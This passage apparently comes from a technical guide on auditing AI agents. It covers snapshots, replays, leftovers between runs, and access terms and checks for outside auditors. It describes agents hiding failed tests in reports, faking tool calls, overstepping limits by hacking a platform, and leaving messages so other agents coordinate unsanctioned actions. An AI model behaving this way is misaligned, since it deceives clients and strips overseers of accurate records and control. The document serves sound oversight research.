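To test whether the deadline made the difference, the auditor cuts the chat back to the end of turn four and asks for the report again without mentioning the contract. This restores the message list exactly, but not the rest of the agent's situation.

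| Left over from turn five | How it can reach the next draw |
|---|---|
| The changed report | The agent opens the file and finds a finished draft |
| The saved note | The software adds it to the system instructions |
| The sent email | The client's thanks arrive in the mailbox |

Suppose the agent hides the failures in 30% of runs with the deadline and in 10% without it. With the note in its instructions, it might hide them in 28% of runs without the deadline. The auditor would compare 30% with 28% and conclude that the deadline hardly matters, when it triples the rate.

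The contamination can also build up. If every draw saves another note, the fiftieth draw starts with up to fifty notes. Comparing the first ten draws with the last ten may reveal this drift, but not a note that was present from the first draw.

Restoring only the file would leave the agent with instructions about a client's wishes and a thank-you message for a report that does not exist. No real run could have produced that combination, and a capable model might well infer from it that it is being tested.

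On some models the auditor may get a warning by accident. With Claude Fable 5.2, for example, the request fails the prefix check because the note has changed the system instructions, and by default the API returns an error. The auditor would get no such warning if the agent fetched the note with a tool.

The email is the hardest part to undo. If the address is real, fifty draws can send fifty emails. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with simulated payments in *ACRFence*. They restored an agent to a point just before a bank transfer that had already gone through, and it paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, it never paid twice. The simulated bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but the agent made up a new number each time. *ACRFence* also lists complaints from users of 12 agent frameworks, including one about resent emails.

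An auditor should therefore give the agent a mail server inside the test environment, with invented recipients. Any email the agent sends is then stored on a machine the auditor controls, so a snapshot can include it.

### Snapshots, reruns and recordings

There are three main ways to take an agent back to an earlier point.

| Method | What it preserves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an environment snapshot | Files, memory and running processes at that moment | Leaves out anything beyond the machine, and sometimes state within it |
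| Rerun all actions from the start | Whatever the same actions reliably recreate | Random numbers or outside services differ, and outside effects happen again |
| Feed recorded tool outputs | Everything the agent read up to the cut | Rebuilds no files, and has no output for a new action |

#### Snapshots

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to restoring an agent. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several restoring methods on software-repair tasks. The last column shows how long it would take to restore the same point for 300 draws, one after another.

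| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore | 300 restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | Under 1 second |
| E2B, whole machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | 2 minutes |
| CubeSandbox, whole machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | 3 minutes |
| Copy the files and rerun the actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s | 71 minutes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. The speed matters for programs that jump between states thousands of times, but an auditor who waits several seconds for every model answer would barely notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second.

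Storage can matter more when the auditor wants to keep every step as a possible branch point. DeltaBox's working memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when there was no limit on what it kept. It can avoid most checkpoints by not saving one for actions that only read files, which accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one test. An auditor can also save checkpoints only before the actions that matter.

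An agent's files and processes have to be restored to the same moment. If only the files are restored, a program that is still running holds contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. Dong and colleagues pause the agent between actions, save both together, and let it continue after a restore only when both are back in place. Their system doesn't restore the operating system's kernel, files outside the task's folder, or any effect on remote services. A whole-machine snapshot covers the kernel and those files, but not the remote effects.

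A snapshot can leave something out even when all the copies restored from it agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. The five copies agreed in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

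The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. All five copies restarted the sequence at the same wrong place, so they matched one another but not the original run. When the researchers saved the position as well, all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing two restored copies can therefore miss this kind of error, so one side of the comparison has to be the original run, continued without a restore.

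If every draw restarts the random numbers from the same saved position, identical actions produce the same tool failures, so fifty draws contain only one sample of that randomness. To estimate a rate, an auditor should give each draw its own random seed and record it. To compare two branches, the auditor can use the same list of seeds in both, which removes some of the noise from the difference between them.

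#### Reruns

Rerunning requires a list of the actions and a fresh copy of the starting environment, but no special software. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) rebuilt software-repair tasks by repeating the recorded commands. In 707 of 708 branches, every command ended with the same return code as before, the number that signals success or a type of error. This is good evidence that rerunning works for tasks of this kind, although two commands can return the same code and leave different files.

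Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, checked more and found more differences. They reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched in 42 cases, and in 68 when they reset the random number generator before every step. Most of the 29 mismatches without these resets were harmless. In 25 of them, the text first differed in a login token's expiry time, and 24 of those runs still ended with the right database. In the other four, all the printed text matched but the database did not.

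In one case, two reconstructions passed every check but still behaved differently. In both, the researchers logged out of a music app and then tried to add a playlist using a login token from earlier in the run. The token worked in one reconstruction but not in the other. One had reused a single token throughout and the other had received twenty, but the run had printed only the first. An agent continuing from these two states could get different results from the same action, and the auditor would probably attribute the difference to the model.

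The study covers one old version of one benchmark, so its rates may not hold elsewhere. It suggests that auditors should compare the state that the next action will depend on, as well as what appeared on the screen.

#### Recorded tool outputs

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a mock replay, in which the agent receives the original tool outputs, from a live replay, in which it acts on systems that may have changed since. A mock replay uses few resources and is safe because the tools don't run again, so it cannot send an email twice.

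The software in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) supplies recorded outputs at chosen steps and runs the others live, so an auditor could use the recording up to the branch point and real tools after it. Recording added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per call. At that size, 2,000 calls would take less than 3 MB. However, the measurements come from six small simulated incidents, and real tool outputs can be much longer.

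A recording is limited because it contains the outputs but not the state behind them. If the agent read a file in turn three, the recording can supply its contents again, but the file will not be on the disk when the agent tries to edit it in turn six. Chawla and Koul give clocks and databases as examples of hidden state that makes a recorded output unreliable. An auditor can restore the machine from a snapshot and use recordings for outside services.

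Recorded outputs soon stop applying after the branch point. Gonuguntla cut runs at 30% of their length and let either the same model or a different one continue at temperature zero. When a different model continued, its actions first differed from the original run's after only 3–8% of the remaining steps. When the same model continued, this happened after 27% of the remaining steps for one model and 74% for the other. An auditor who kept supplying recorded outputs after the actions differed would be giving the agent results for actions it had not taken.

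The software therefore needs a rule for unmatched requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different requests. By default, *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agents, ends the replay with an error if a call has no recorded response or a recorded response goes unused. Stopping is better than returning the nearest match, but it discards the branches in which the agent did something new, which may be the ones the auditor cares about. Both teams that investigated Mythos 5 had a model invent the missing outputs instead.

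### What stays outside every copy

A provider's tools can depend on a session's history in ways that a transcript does not show. Since 7 October, the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user message, a search result or a page the tool fetched earlier. It does not open addresses that appear only in the system instructions or an attached document. If an auditor rebuilds a session by attaching the old transcript as a document, the model can read the addresses in it but cannot open them, and it may then act differently for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

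An organisation's administrators can also limit which websites Anthropic's search and fetch tools return, so a second auditor with different account settings may get different search results from the same request. Anyone who publishes a transcript should include these settings.

Managed Agents can also start a workflow, in which the server runs many other agents in the background and combines their results. Returning the main agent's text to an earlier turn does not stop these background agents. Before rewinding, the auditor should cancel each one or wait for it to finish, and check whether any of them wrote to shared files.

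An auditor restoring an agent also has to account for time. Across their runs, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in saved agent state whose meaning depended on outside conditions. The most common was "now", which appeared 222 times. If an agent wrote "the client signs tomorrow" on Monday and the auditor restores the agent on Thursday, the sentence is false. The auditor can set back the test machine's clock, but remote services use their own clocks and may reject an expired login. Writing exact dates into the scenario avoids part of the problem.

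Some changes to remote services can be reversed with a second action that cancels the first. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for databases. It saves the original rows before each change. When the agent returns to an earlier state, the software restores those rows in reverse order, along with the local files and processes. It rejects any operation it has no way to undo. In tests on system and database administration, managing the state added 1–3% to task time.

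However, Guo and colleagues designed it to help agents learn from their mistakes, so after a rollback it keeps the agent's messages and adds a description of what happened on the abandoned attempt. An auditor needs the agent to have no record of that attempt, and would have to omit the description and cut back the messages. Planarian also blocks a new parallel branch from using a database that supports only this kind of undo and cannot make separate copies of itself, because the branches would otherwise change each other's data.

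Once a person has read an agent's email, no later action can make them forget it. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system in which a restore leaves the state of outside providers unchanged and preserves the record of outside effects. Auditors also need such a record, stored where the agent cannot read it.

### When parallel runs affect one another

Runs that start from perfect copies can still influence each other later. The clearest example is UK AISI's July 2026 test of Mythos 5 and other models, in which the institute reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents. It also left login details in a public place, according to iTnews, and later added instructions for how the agents should coordinate. Agents in later runs found and used what it had left.

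The agents ran in separate virtual machines, but they could write to the same places on the internet. After the first message, a later run was no longer an independent test of whether an agent would do such things unprompted.

If the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, the nine with unsanctioned actions would put the true rate between about 11% and 35% at 95% confidence. A simple invented model shows how misleading that range could be. Suppose the runs take place one after another, and an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs when it finds nothing. Once one agent has misbehaved and left material behind, every later agent finds it and misbehaves 30% of the time. The expected number of runs with misbehaviour is

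43 × 0.30 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.95⁴³) / 0.05 ≈ 8.5

which is close to nine, although the rate for an isolated agent is only 5%. The total would also vary much more from one batch to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 runs compared with 2.6 for independent runs at the same average rate. In about 11% of batches, nothing would happen at all. Nobody knows whether the real runs followed this pattern, but the count of nine cannot rule it out.

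Parallel runs may also share private places, such as a memory store, mailbox, database or folder of downloaded software. Each run should have its own copy of these and its own login details, and the auditor should block writing to any site that another run can read. If material still leaks, the runs that began before it appeared are still independent, so the auditor can report those separately and repeat the rest.

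### A reset test

Before an audit, the auditor can check for leftovers by planting a harmless marker, rolling back and looking for it everywhere.

1. Choose a different invented word for each place that can hold state: the chat, the provider's stored conversation, the memory store, a file, a running process, the test mailbox, a test web page and any other agent. A word that survives then identifies its own route.
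2. Save a checkpoint. Then plant the words in the form each place normally stores. A memory system may ignore a random word but save a sentence such as "Our team calls this report the Tavorin sheet."
3. Confirm that each word is there. If the search cannot find a word before the rollback, its absence afterwards means nothing.
4. Roll back exactly as in the real audit.
5. Search every place directly, including logs and temporary folders that the agent can read. Search again after the session ends, in case the memory system saves its notes late.
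6. Start several new continuations and ask the agent what the team calls the report.

A direct search for the word is stronger evidence than the agent's answers. If the agent never mentions the word in 20 continuations, it could still mention it in up to 14% of continuations (95% confidence). It could also have read the word without repeating it.

The same words can test whether parallel runs are separate. The auditor gives each run its own word and searches every run for the others' words. The auditor should keep checking during the real audit, because agents may find a shared place nobody had thought of.

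A marker shows only that something new has survived, so the auditor needs another test for what is missing, such as a program that should still be running or a login that has lapsed. The auditor should let the original run continue with a fixed script of actions, restore the checkpoint on another machine, and run the same script there. The script should use every tool in the audit, and the auditor should compare the files, databases and outputs from the two runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's result is the reason for using the original run, since two restored copies could share the same fault.

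If the two differ, the auditor can look for the cause one kind of state at a time, beginning with random numbers and the clock. The auditor does not need an exact match to estimate a rate, as long as the differences between the restored and original environments do not change what the agent does. The auditor can check this by drawing a few dozen answers from each environment, though so small a sample would detect only large effects.

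Some of the provider's systems will remain untested. An outside auditor can search for a marker in a memory store or mailbox on their own machine, but can check the provider's hidden session data only by asking the agent questions and seeing whether the marker appears in its answers. The provider's engineers could search that data directly.

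## Access arrangements that would restore the guarantees

Auditors usually need only limited extra permissions, not a copy of the weights, to regain most of the guarantees they lose with an ordinary account. Developers already use several of these permissions themselves or have granted them to a few outsiders.

| What an ordinary account prevents | Guarantee affected | Least access that restores it | Status | What the auditor still takes on trust |
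|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an early turn and keeping the later hidden reasoning | One change at a time | An auditor account exempt from the prefix check, or replay run by the developer | Older accounts had the exemption until Fable 5.2. Developers run replays in-house. Both are only proposals for auditors | That the model received the edit and its old reasoning |
| Giving another institution a transcript with its reasoning | Repeatability by others | Linked accounts for named auditors | Exists within one parent organisation | That the reasoning is the original |
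| Starting the model's answer | Same starting point | Prefill on a restricted endpoint | Exists on older models and in Anthropic's own replays | That the endpoint runs the model customers use |
| Reading the probability of a rare answer | None, but rare rates cost too much to measure | A service that scores a text the auditor supplies | Proposed. Some APIs used to return log-probabilities | That the scores are correct |
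| Holding the model still | Same starting point, repeatability by others | A pinned version with a deterministic mode | Deterministic software exists for open-weight models. Proposed for closed ones | That the pinned version matches the public one |
| Drawing enough samples in time | None, but rates stay imprecise | A reserved quota | Exists by private arrangement | Very little |
| Restoring an agent that ran on the developer's machines | Same starting point | Environment snapshots and retained logs | Snapshot software exists, and developers have shared logs | That the logs are complete |

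### What each permission involves

Exempting an auditor from the prefix check should be easy for the developer, since Anthropic already exempts older accounts on Claude Opus 5.5. The reasoning would stay encrypted.

A prefill endpoint has to specify where the auditor's text is inserted. The most useful version would let the auditor write the first sentence of the model's hidden reasoning without reading the rest. An outsider with this write-only access could have repeated Anthropic's prefill experiment on its unnamed research model, because the experiment measured only what the model did after the prefill.

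A scoring service would work similarly. The auditor sends a prompt and a possible answer, and the server returns the answer's log-probability after each of, say, 100 sampled passages of reasoning, without showing the auditor the reasoning.

The developer worries that log-probabilities reveal the model's architecture. A model computes the scores of all possible next tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and anyone with enough scores can work out the list's length. For a list of 8,000 numbers, this would take roughly 8,000 scores after each of 8,000 different prefixes, or 64 million scores. An auditor who tests 50 rare answers at 20 branch points, with 100 passages of reasoning each, needs 100,000 scores. A cap at that level would protect the architecture and still allow these tests. The service could also round each score to the nearest 0.1, which changes a probability by at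 most about 5%.

Pinning a version ties up computing capacity because the developer has to keep running a model after replacing it. The auditor can check that the pinned version matches the public model by sending the same control prompts to both. This check is impossible before a release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the final weeks that evaluators test something different from what the company deploys.

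Reserved quotas have made a large difference in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI raised their limit on request from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million. At the higher limit, 30,000 draws from a 100,000-token prefix would take about eight minutes, compared with 3.9 days at the public limit for Grok 4.20. Few universities could pay for a quota of that size, but OpenAI also supplied the API credits, of which METR used about $400,000.

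The same investigation shows how much an audit can depend on logs. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select 1,196 more, some of them overlapping. Most transcripts still lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset. Over 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked. A log is therefore good evidence only if the developer stores it where the agent cannot write.

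METR could not replay anything on the main model involved in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is reasonable, but it removes the best way to find out why the model did so. An access agreement should require the developer to preserve such a model and allow supervised replays on an isolated machine.

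### What laws and codes require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code does not specify what this means in practice. An appropriate arrangement may follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and the researchers propose an access level for each.

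| Level | What the evaluator can use | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model through an API, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, the full reasoning, and a switch for the safety classifiers | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Level 1, plus fine-tuning, a choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
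| 3 | Level 2, plus the model's activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective, and the classifiers themselves | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Each level also includes more information about training, internal tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

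None of the levels explicitly includes prefill or replay from an edited transcript. Level 1 would let an auditor read the hidden reasoning, which would remove much of the guesswork about what the prefix contains. But it would not necessarily let the auditor cut the reasoning at a sentence and continue from there, and a developer could grant everything listed at level 2 while still rejecting every edited conversation. The provisions of the Code that Charnock and colleagues cite cover time, past test results, system prompts, relevant training data and access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, but they do not name replay, prefill or log-probabilities.

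Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover a replay, though the article doesn't mention one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require developers to give those evaluators any particular access.

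*Frontier AI Auditing* has a longer list of what companies could provide, including control over sampling settings, output probabilities, reasoning traces, earlier versions of the model, system logs, and the rules a service uses to route requests between models. The routing rules would show whether two branches went to different models. The paper also calls for permissive rate limits and enough computing power to repeat tests. It too omits prefill and replay, probably because people who write access lists tend to have capability tests in mind. In those tests, the auditor wants the model's best performance and seldom needs to return to the middle of a conversation.

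One of its recommendations is that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as standards for financial auditors already provide. This would give auditors some leverage. For example, if a developer claims that a model never conceals test failures but refuses the replay that could check this, the auditor would report the claim as unsupported.

### What Anthropic has agreed with METR

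Contracts have expanded access faster than the law has. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's own four cybersecurity incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, twice the Code's 20 business days. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both must agree to any extension. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on the incidents.

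The agreement led Anthropic to find another incident before METR began its work. Anthropic's first search for incidents had missed a group of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and one contained the fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly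 defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover.

This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, with redactions on similar terms. Anthropic has not published a list of permitted operations. METR's staff can presumably run most of the experiments in the table at the start of this section, but evaluators in the lowest tier have no assurance that they can.

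Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as an alternative to publishing everything, because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. All of this remains voluntary, and Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

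Good access does not guarantee full disclosure. METR used about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data to study how fast the company's research is accelerating. METR called the access unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had obtained better terms for its pilot exercise in early 2026, in which the participating companies had no right to approve its industry-wide report.

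### The developers' objections

Developers worry most about copying. That is a good reason to refuse access to anonymous accounts, but a weak reason to refuse it to a known organisation that has signed a contract and cannot read the hidden reasoning.

Log-probabilities can reveal a model's architecture, but a capped scoring service removes most of that risk. Information that bears on both trade secrets and safety is harder to handle. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Replay largely avoids the problem because an auditor can test whether a remark about a contract changes the model's answer without knowing how the model works inside.

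Misuse is the most serious objection to giving auditors a model with its safety classifiers off or a version without refusal training. An evaluator might abuse that access or lose control of it. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. The theft would have been much worse if the key had given access to an unfiltered model.

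Most audits of honesty don't need an unfiltered model. For those that do, the auditor can work at the developer's offices or on a monitored company device, with an account that expires automatically. Charnock and colleagues also recommend recording every action and giving each evaluator only the information the task requires. Auditors can keep their own records too. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes automatically monitoring most of its platforms' logs, periodically reviewing who has access, and testing security at least once a year. Such measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, as the theft of METR's key shows.

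An evaluator that works for several developers could also pass knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. Companies that examine each other's books before a merger handle the same problem with "clean teams", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. An auditing organisation with enough staff could assign different people to competing developers.

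Audits also take staff time and money. During METR's six days at OpenAI, nine of the company's researchers spoke with METR at some length while still conducting their own investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit of a few weeks to a few months with limited access, and $1 million or more for a deeper one. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time. A written specification for replays would also help, because engineers could build the software once and use it for every auditor.

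### Letting the developer run the replay

Developer-run replay addresses most of these objections. The auditor sends a list of requests, each specifying a transcript, where to cut it, what to edit and how many samples to draw. The developer's staff run them on internal systems and return the visible answers. The model's reasoning stays on the developer's servers, there is no special endpoint for anyone to steal, and the method works even for a model the developer has withdrawn.

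However, the audited company then runs the tests itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, and this arrangement lets it do both. The company could get a setting wrong by accident, run a batch several times and deliver the mildest result, alter individual answers, or use a different model. Running the tests also shows the company what the auditor suspects.

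Selective delivery matters most for rare behavior. If the true rate is 0.5% and the auditor orders 300 draws, a single batch contains no instance 22% of the time. If the developer runs ten batches and delivers the one with the fewest instances, the auditor receives a batch with no instance 92% of the time. For a more common behavior, with a true rate of 10%, the lowest of ten such batches would still show a rate of about 7.3% on average.

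#### Commitments made in advance

A commitment prevents this kind of selection. It relies on a hash, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string.

1. The developer hashes the model's weights and serving settings and gives the auditor the result.
2. The auditor sends the orders, with a random seed for every draw.
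3. The developer runs the orders in a deterministic mode and returns the answers.

Every order then has exactly one correct answer, so rerunning the batch would produce the same results. The auditor can also make a commitment by hashing the grading and analysis plan before any results arrive. The developer then can't accuse the auditor of choosing the analysis afterwards to suit a conclusion.

A hash doesn't prove that the developer ran the model it hashed. The spot reruns described below are meant to check this.

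#### Hidden controls

The auditor can check the developer's replays by ordering some whose results it already knows from an ordinary account. A discrepancy would indicate a problem, for example if the model conceals the failures in 30% of answers on the public API but in only 12% of the developer's replays of the same conversation.

The developer must not be able to recognise these controls. An ordinary account can only measure conversations with intact reasoning, so unedited controls would stand out among the real orders, which contain edits. The auditor can disguise a control by making a sham edit to an early message. The control's rate should then stay close to the public rate, although even a harmless rewording may shift it slightly.

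Controls reliably detect only fairly large shifts. With 400 draws on each side and a rate of 30%, the auditor has an 80% chance of noticing a shift of nine percentage points and will usually miss a three-point shift. Controls are good at catching a wrong model version or a forgotten setting, but they cannot catch a developer that answers all orders correctly except those with alarming results.

#### Spot reruns

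After the results arrive, the auditor picks some at random and has the developer reproduce them in front of a witness, who could be from the auditor's staff or a government institute. The witness first checks that the hash of the weights on the machine matches the commitment, then that each seed gives the delivered answer. If the developer altered 3% of the results, 100 reruns have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered result.

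METR did something similar with OpenAI's records. Because it could not search OpenAI's systems directly, it took 100 random messages that the agents had sent and searched its transcripts for the action behind each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. It had also reconstructed the times of individual actions, and OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 tool calls so that METR could test the reconstruction. Checks like these take little work and need only a small amount of extra access.

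| Fault | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong version or setting by mistake | Hidden controls |
| Several batches run, the mildest delivered | Auditor's seeds, with spot reruns |
| Individual answers altered | Spot reruns |
| A different model used for the whole order | Hash of the weights during a witnessed rerun |
| The tested model differs from the public one | Hidden controls, if the difference is large |
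| The developer trains the next model on the auditor's questions | None, so the contract has to forbid it |

Together these checks make deliberate cheating difficult and risky, but they depend on a deterministic mode. Without one, a rerun gives a different answer each time, and the witness can only compare rates.

Grading needs its own rules because the auditor can grade visible answers without help, but not hidden reasoning. To find out what the hidden reasoning mentions, the developer has to apply the auditor's grading instructions and return only the labels, probably using one of its own models. METR faced this problem at OpenAI, where it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident involving copies of the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. A witness could check the labels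 by reading a random sample of the reasoning on site.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could replace the witness. It is a sealed area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner inspect or interfere with it. The processor signs a statement identifying exactly which program it is running. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the orders and the grader, and each side receives only the results both agreed to release.

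Running an audit in a secure enclave would hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's secrets from the auditor. The non-profit OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in enclaves on NVIDIA H100 processors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, those tests covered only small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

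An auditor who uses an enclave also has to trust the maker of the processor. The signed statement shows which weights ran, but not whether customers get the same ones. For now, a hash, a seed and a witness provide much of the same protection on ordinary machines.

### Draft terms for an imaginary audit

Suppose the auditor of the 40 software tests wants to find out whether the remark that the client signs tomorrow makes a reasoning model hide the three failures. The auditor proposes these terms:

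1. The developer keeps one named version of the model available, with unchanged settings, for the six weeks of the audit and for a year afterwards. If anything changes, it tells the auditor within one working day.
2. The auditor can make 30,000 requests a week, and the developer pays for them.
3. The auditor may edit any visible message and keep all later reasoning. If the developer prefers, it will run up to 2,000 replays on the auditor's orders within five working days.
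4. For such replays, the developer hashes the weights and settings beforehand and uses the auditor's seeds. It reruns up to 100 results in front of the auditor.
5. The auditor may write up to 50 tokens at the start of the model's answer or its hidden reasoning.
6. The developer returns up to 100,000 rounded log-probabilities for texts that the auditor supplies.
7. Every response states which model produced it and whether a classifier intervened. The developer keeps complete logs for two years.
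8. The developer doesn't suspend the auditor's account for requests within the agreed scope, and it doesn't use those requests for training.
9. Only named people on registered machines may use the access, which ends automatically with the contract.
10. The auditor publishes without the developer's approval. The developer may remove information only from categories listed in the contract, and the report marks every removal.
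11. If the developer refuses a request, it gives a written reason, and the report prints it.

The last two terms resemble a proposal METR made the day before Anthropic announced its new arrangement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

In this example, the developer rejects terms 5 and 6 and chooses to run the replays itself. The auditor orders 400 draws with the original deadline, lightly reworded, and 400 with a contract that the client signed last week. The model hides the failures in 120 of the first group and 84 of the second. In 400 draws of the original conversation on an ordinary account, it hides them in 124, which is close to the developer's 120.

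The auditor then has 100 of the 800 results rerun, and all of them match. At 95% confidence, this means the developer altered fewer than about 24 of the results (3%). The two groups differ by 36, so undetected alterations could not have produced the whole difference.

The report now has to explain all this to readers who were not there. METR's investigation at OpenAI is a useful model. It states on the first page whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions, and it separates what OpenAI attested from what METR checked. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tries to mark each conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. It also judges the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them. A disclosure paragraph for the imaginary audit could read:

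The auditor tested one fixed version of the model over six weeks. The developer did not let the auditor edit earlier messages while keeping the model's hidden reasoning, so the developer's staff ran 800 replays on the auditor's instructions. The model hid the failed tests in 30% of replays when the client was about to sign the contract and in 21% when the client had already signed, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 3 to 15). Using its own account, the auditor obtained 31% for the first situation. It also watched the developer rerun 100 randomly chosen replays, and every answer matched. The developer states that customers use the same version. The auditor's control prompts showed no difference, but they could have missed a small one. Citing trade secrets, the developer refused to let the auditor write the opening words of the model's answers or see log-probabilities.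 The auditor therefore does not know how the model continues once it begins to admit a failure. None of 500 ordinary summaries began with such an admission, so the true share is probably below 0.6%. The auditor did not read the hidden reasoning and draws no conclusion about why the model hid the failures. The developer removed one sentence about training from this report, but the removal does not affect the findings. The prompts, seeds and answers are public, but repeating the 800 replays requires the developer's help.
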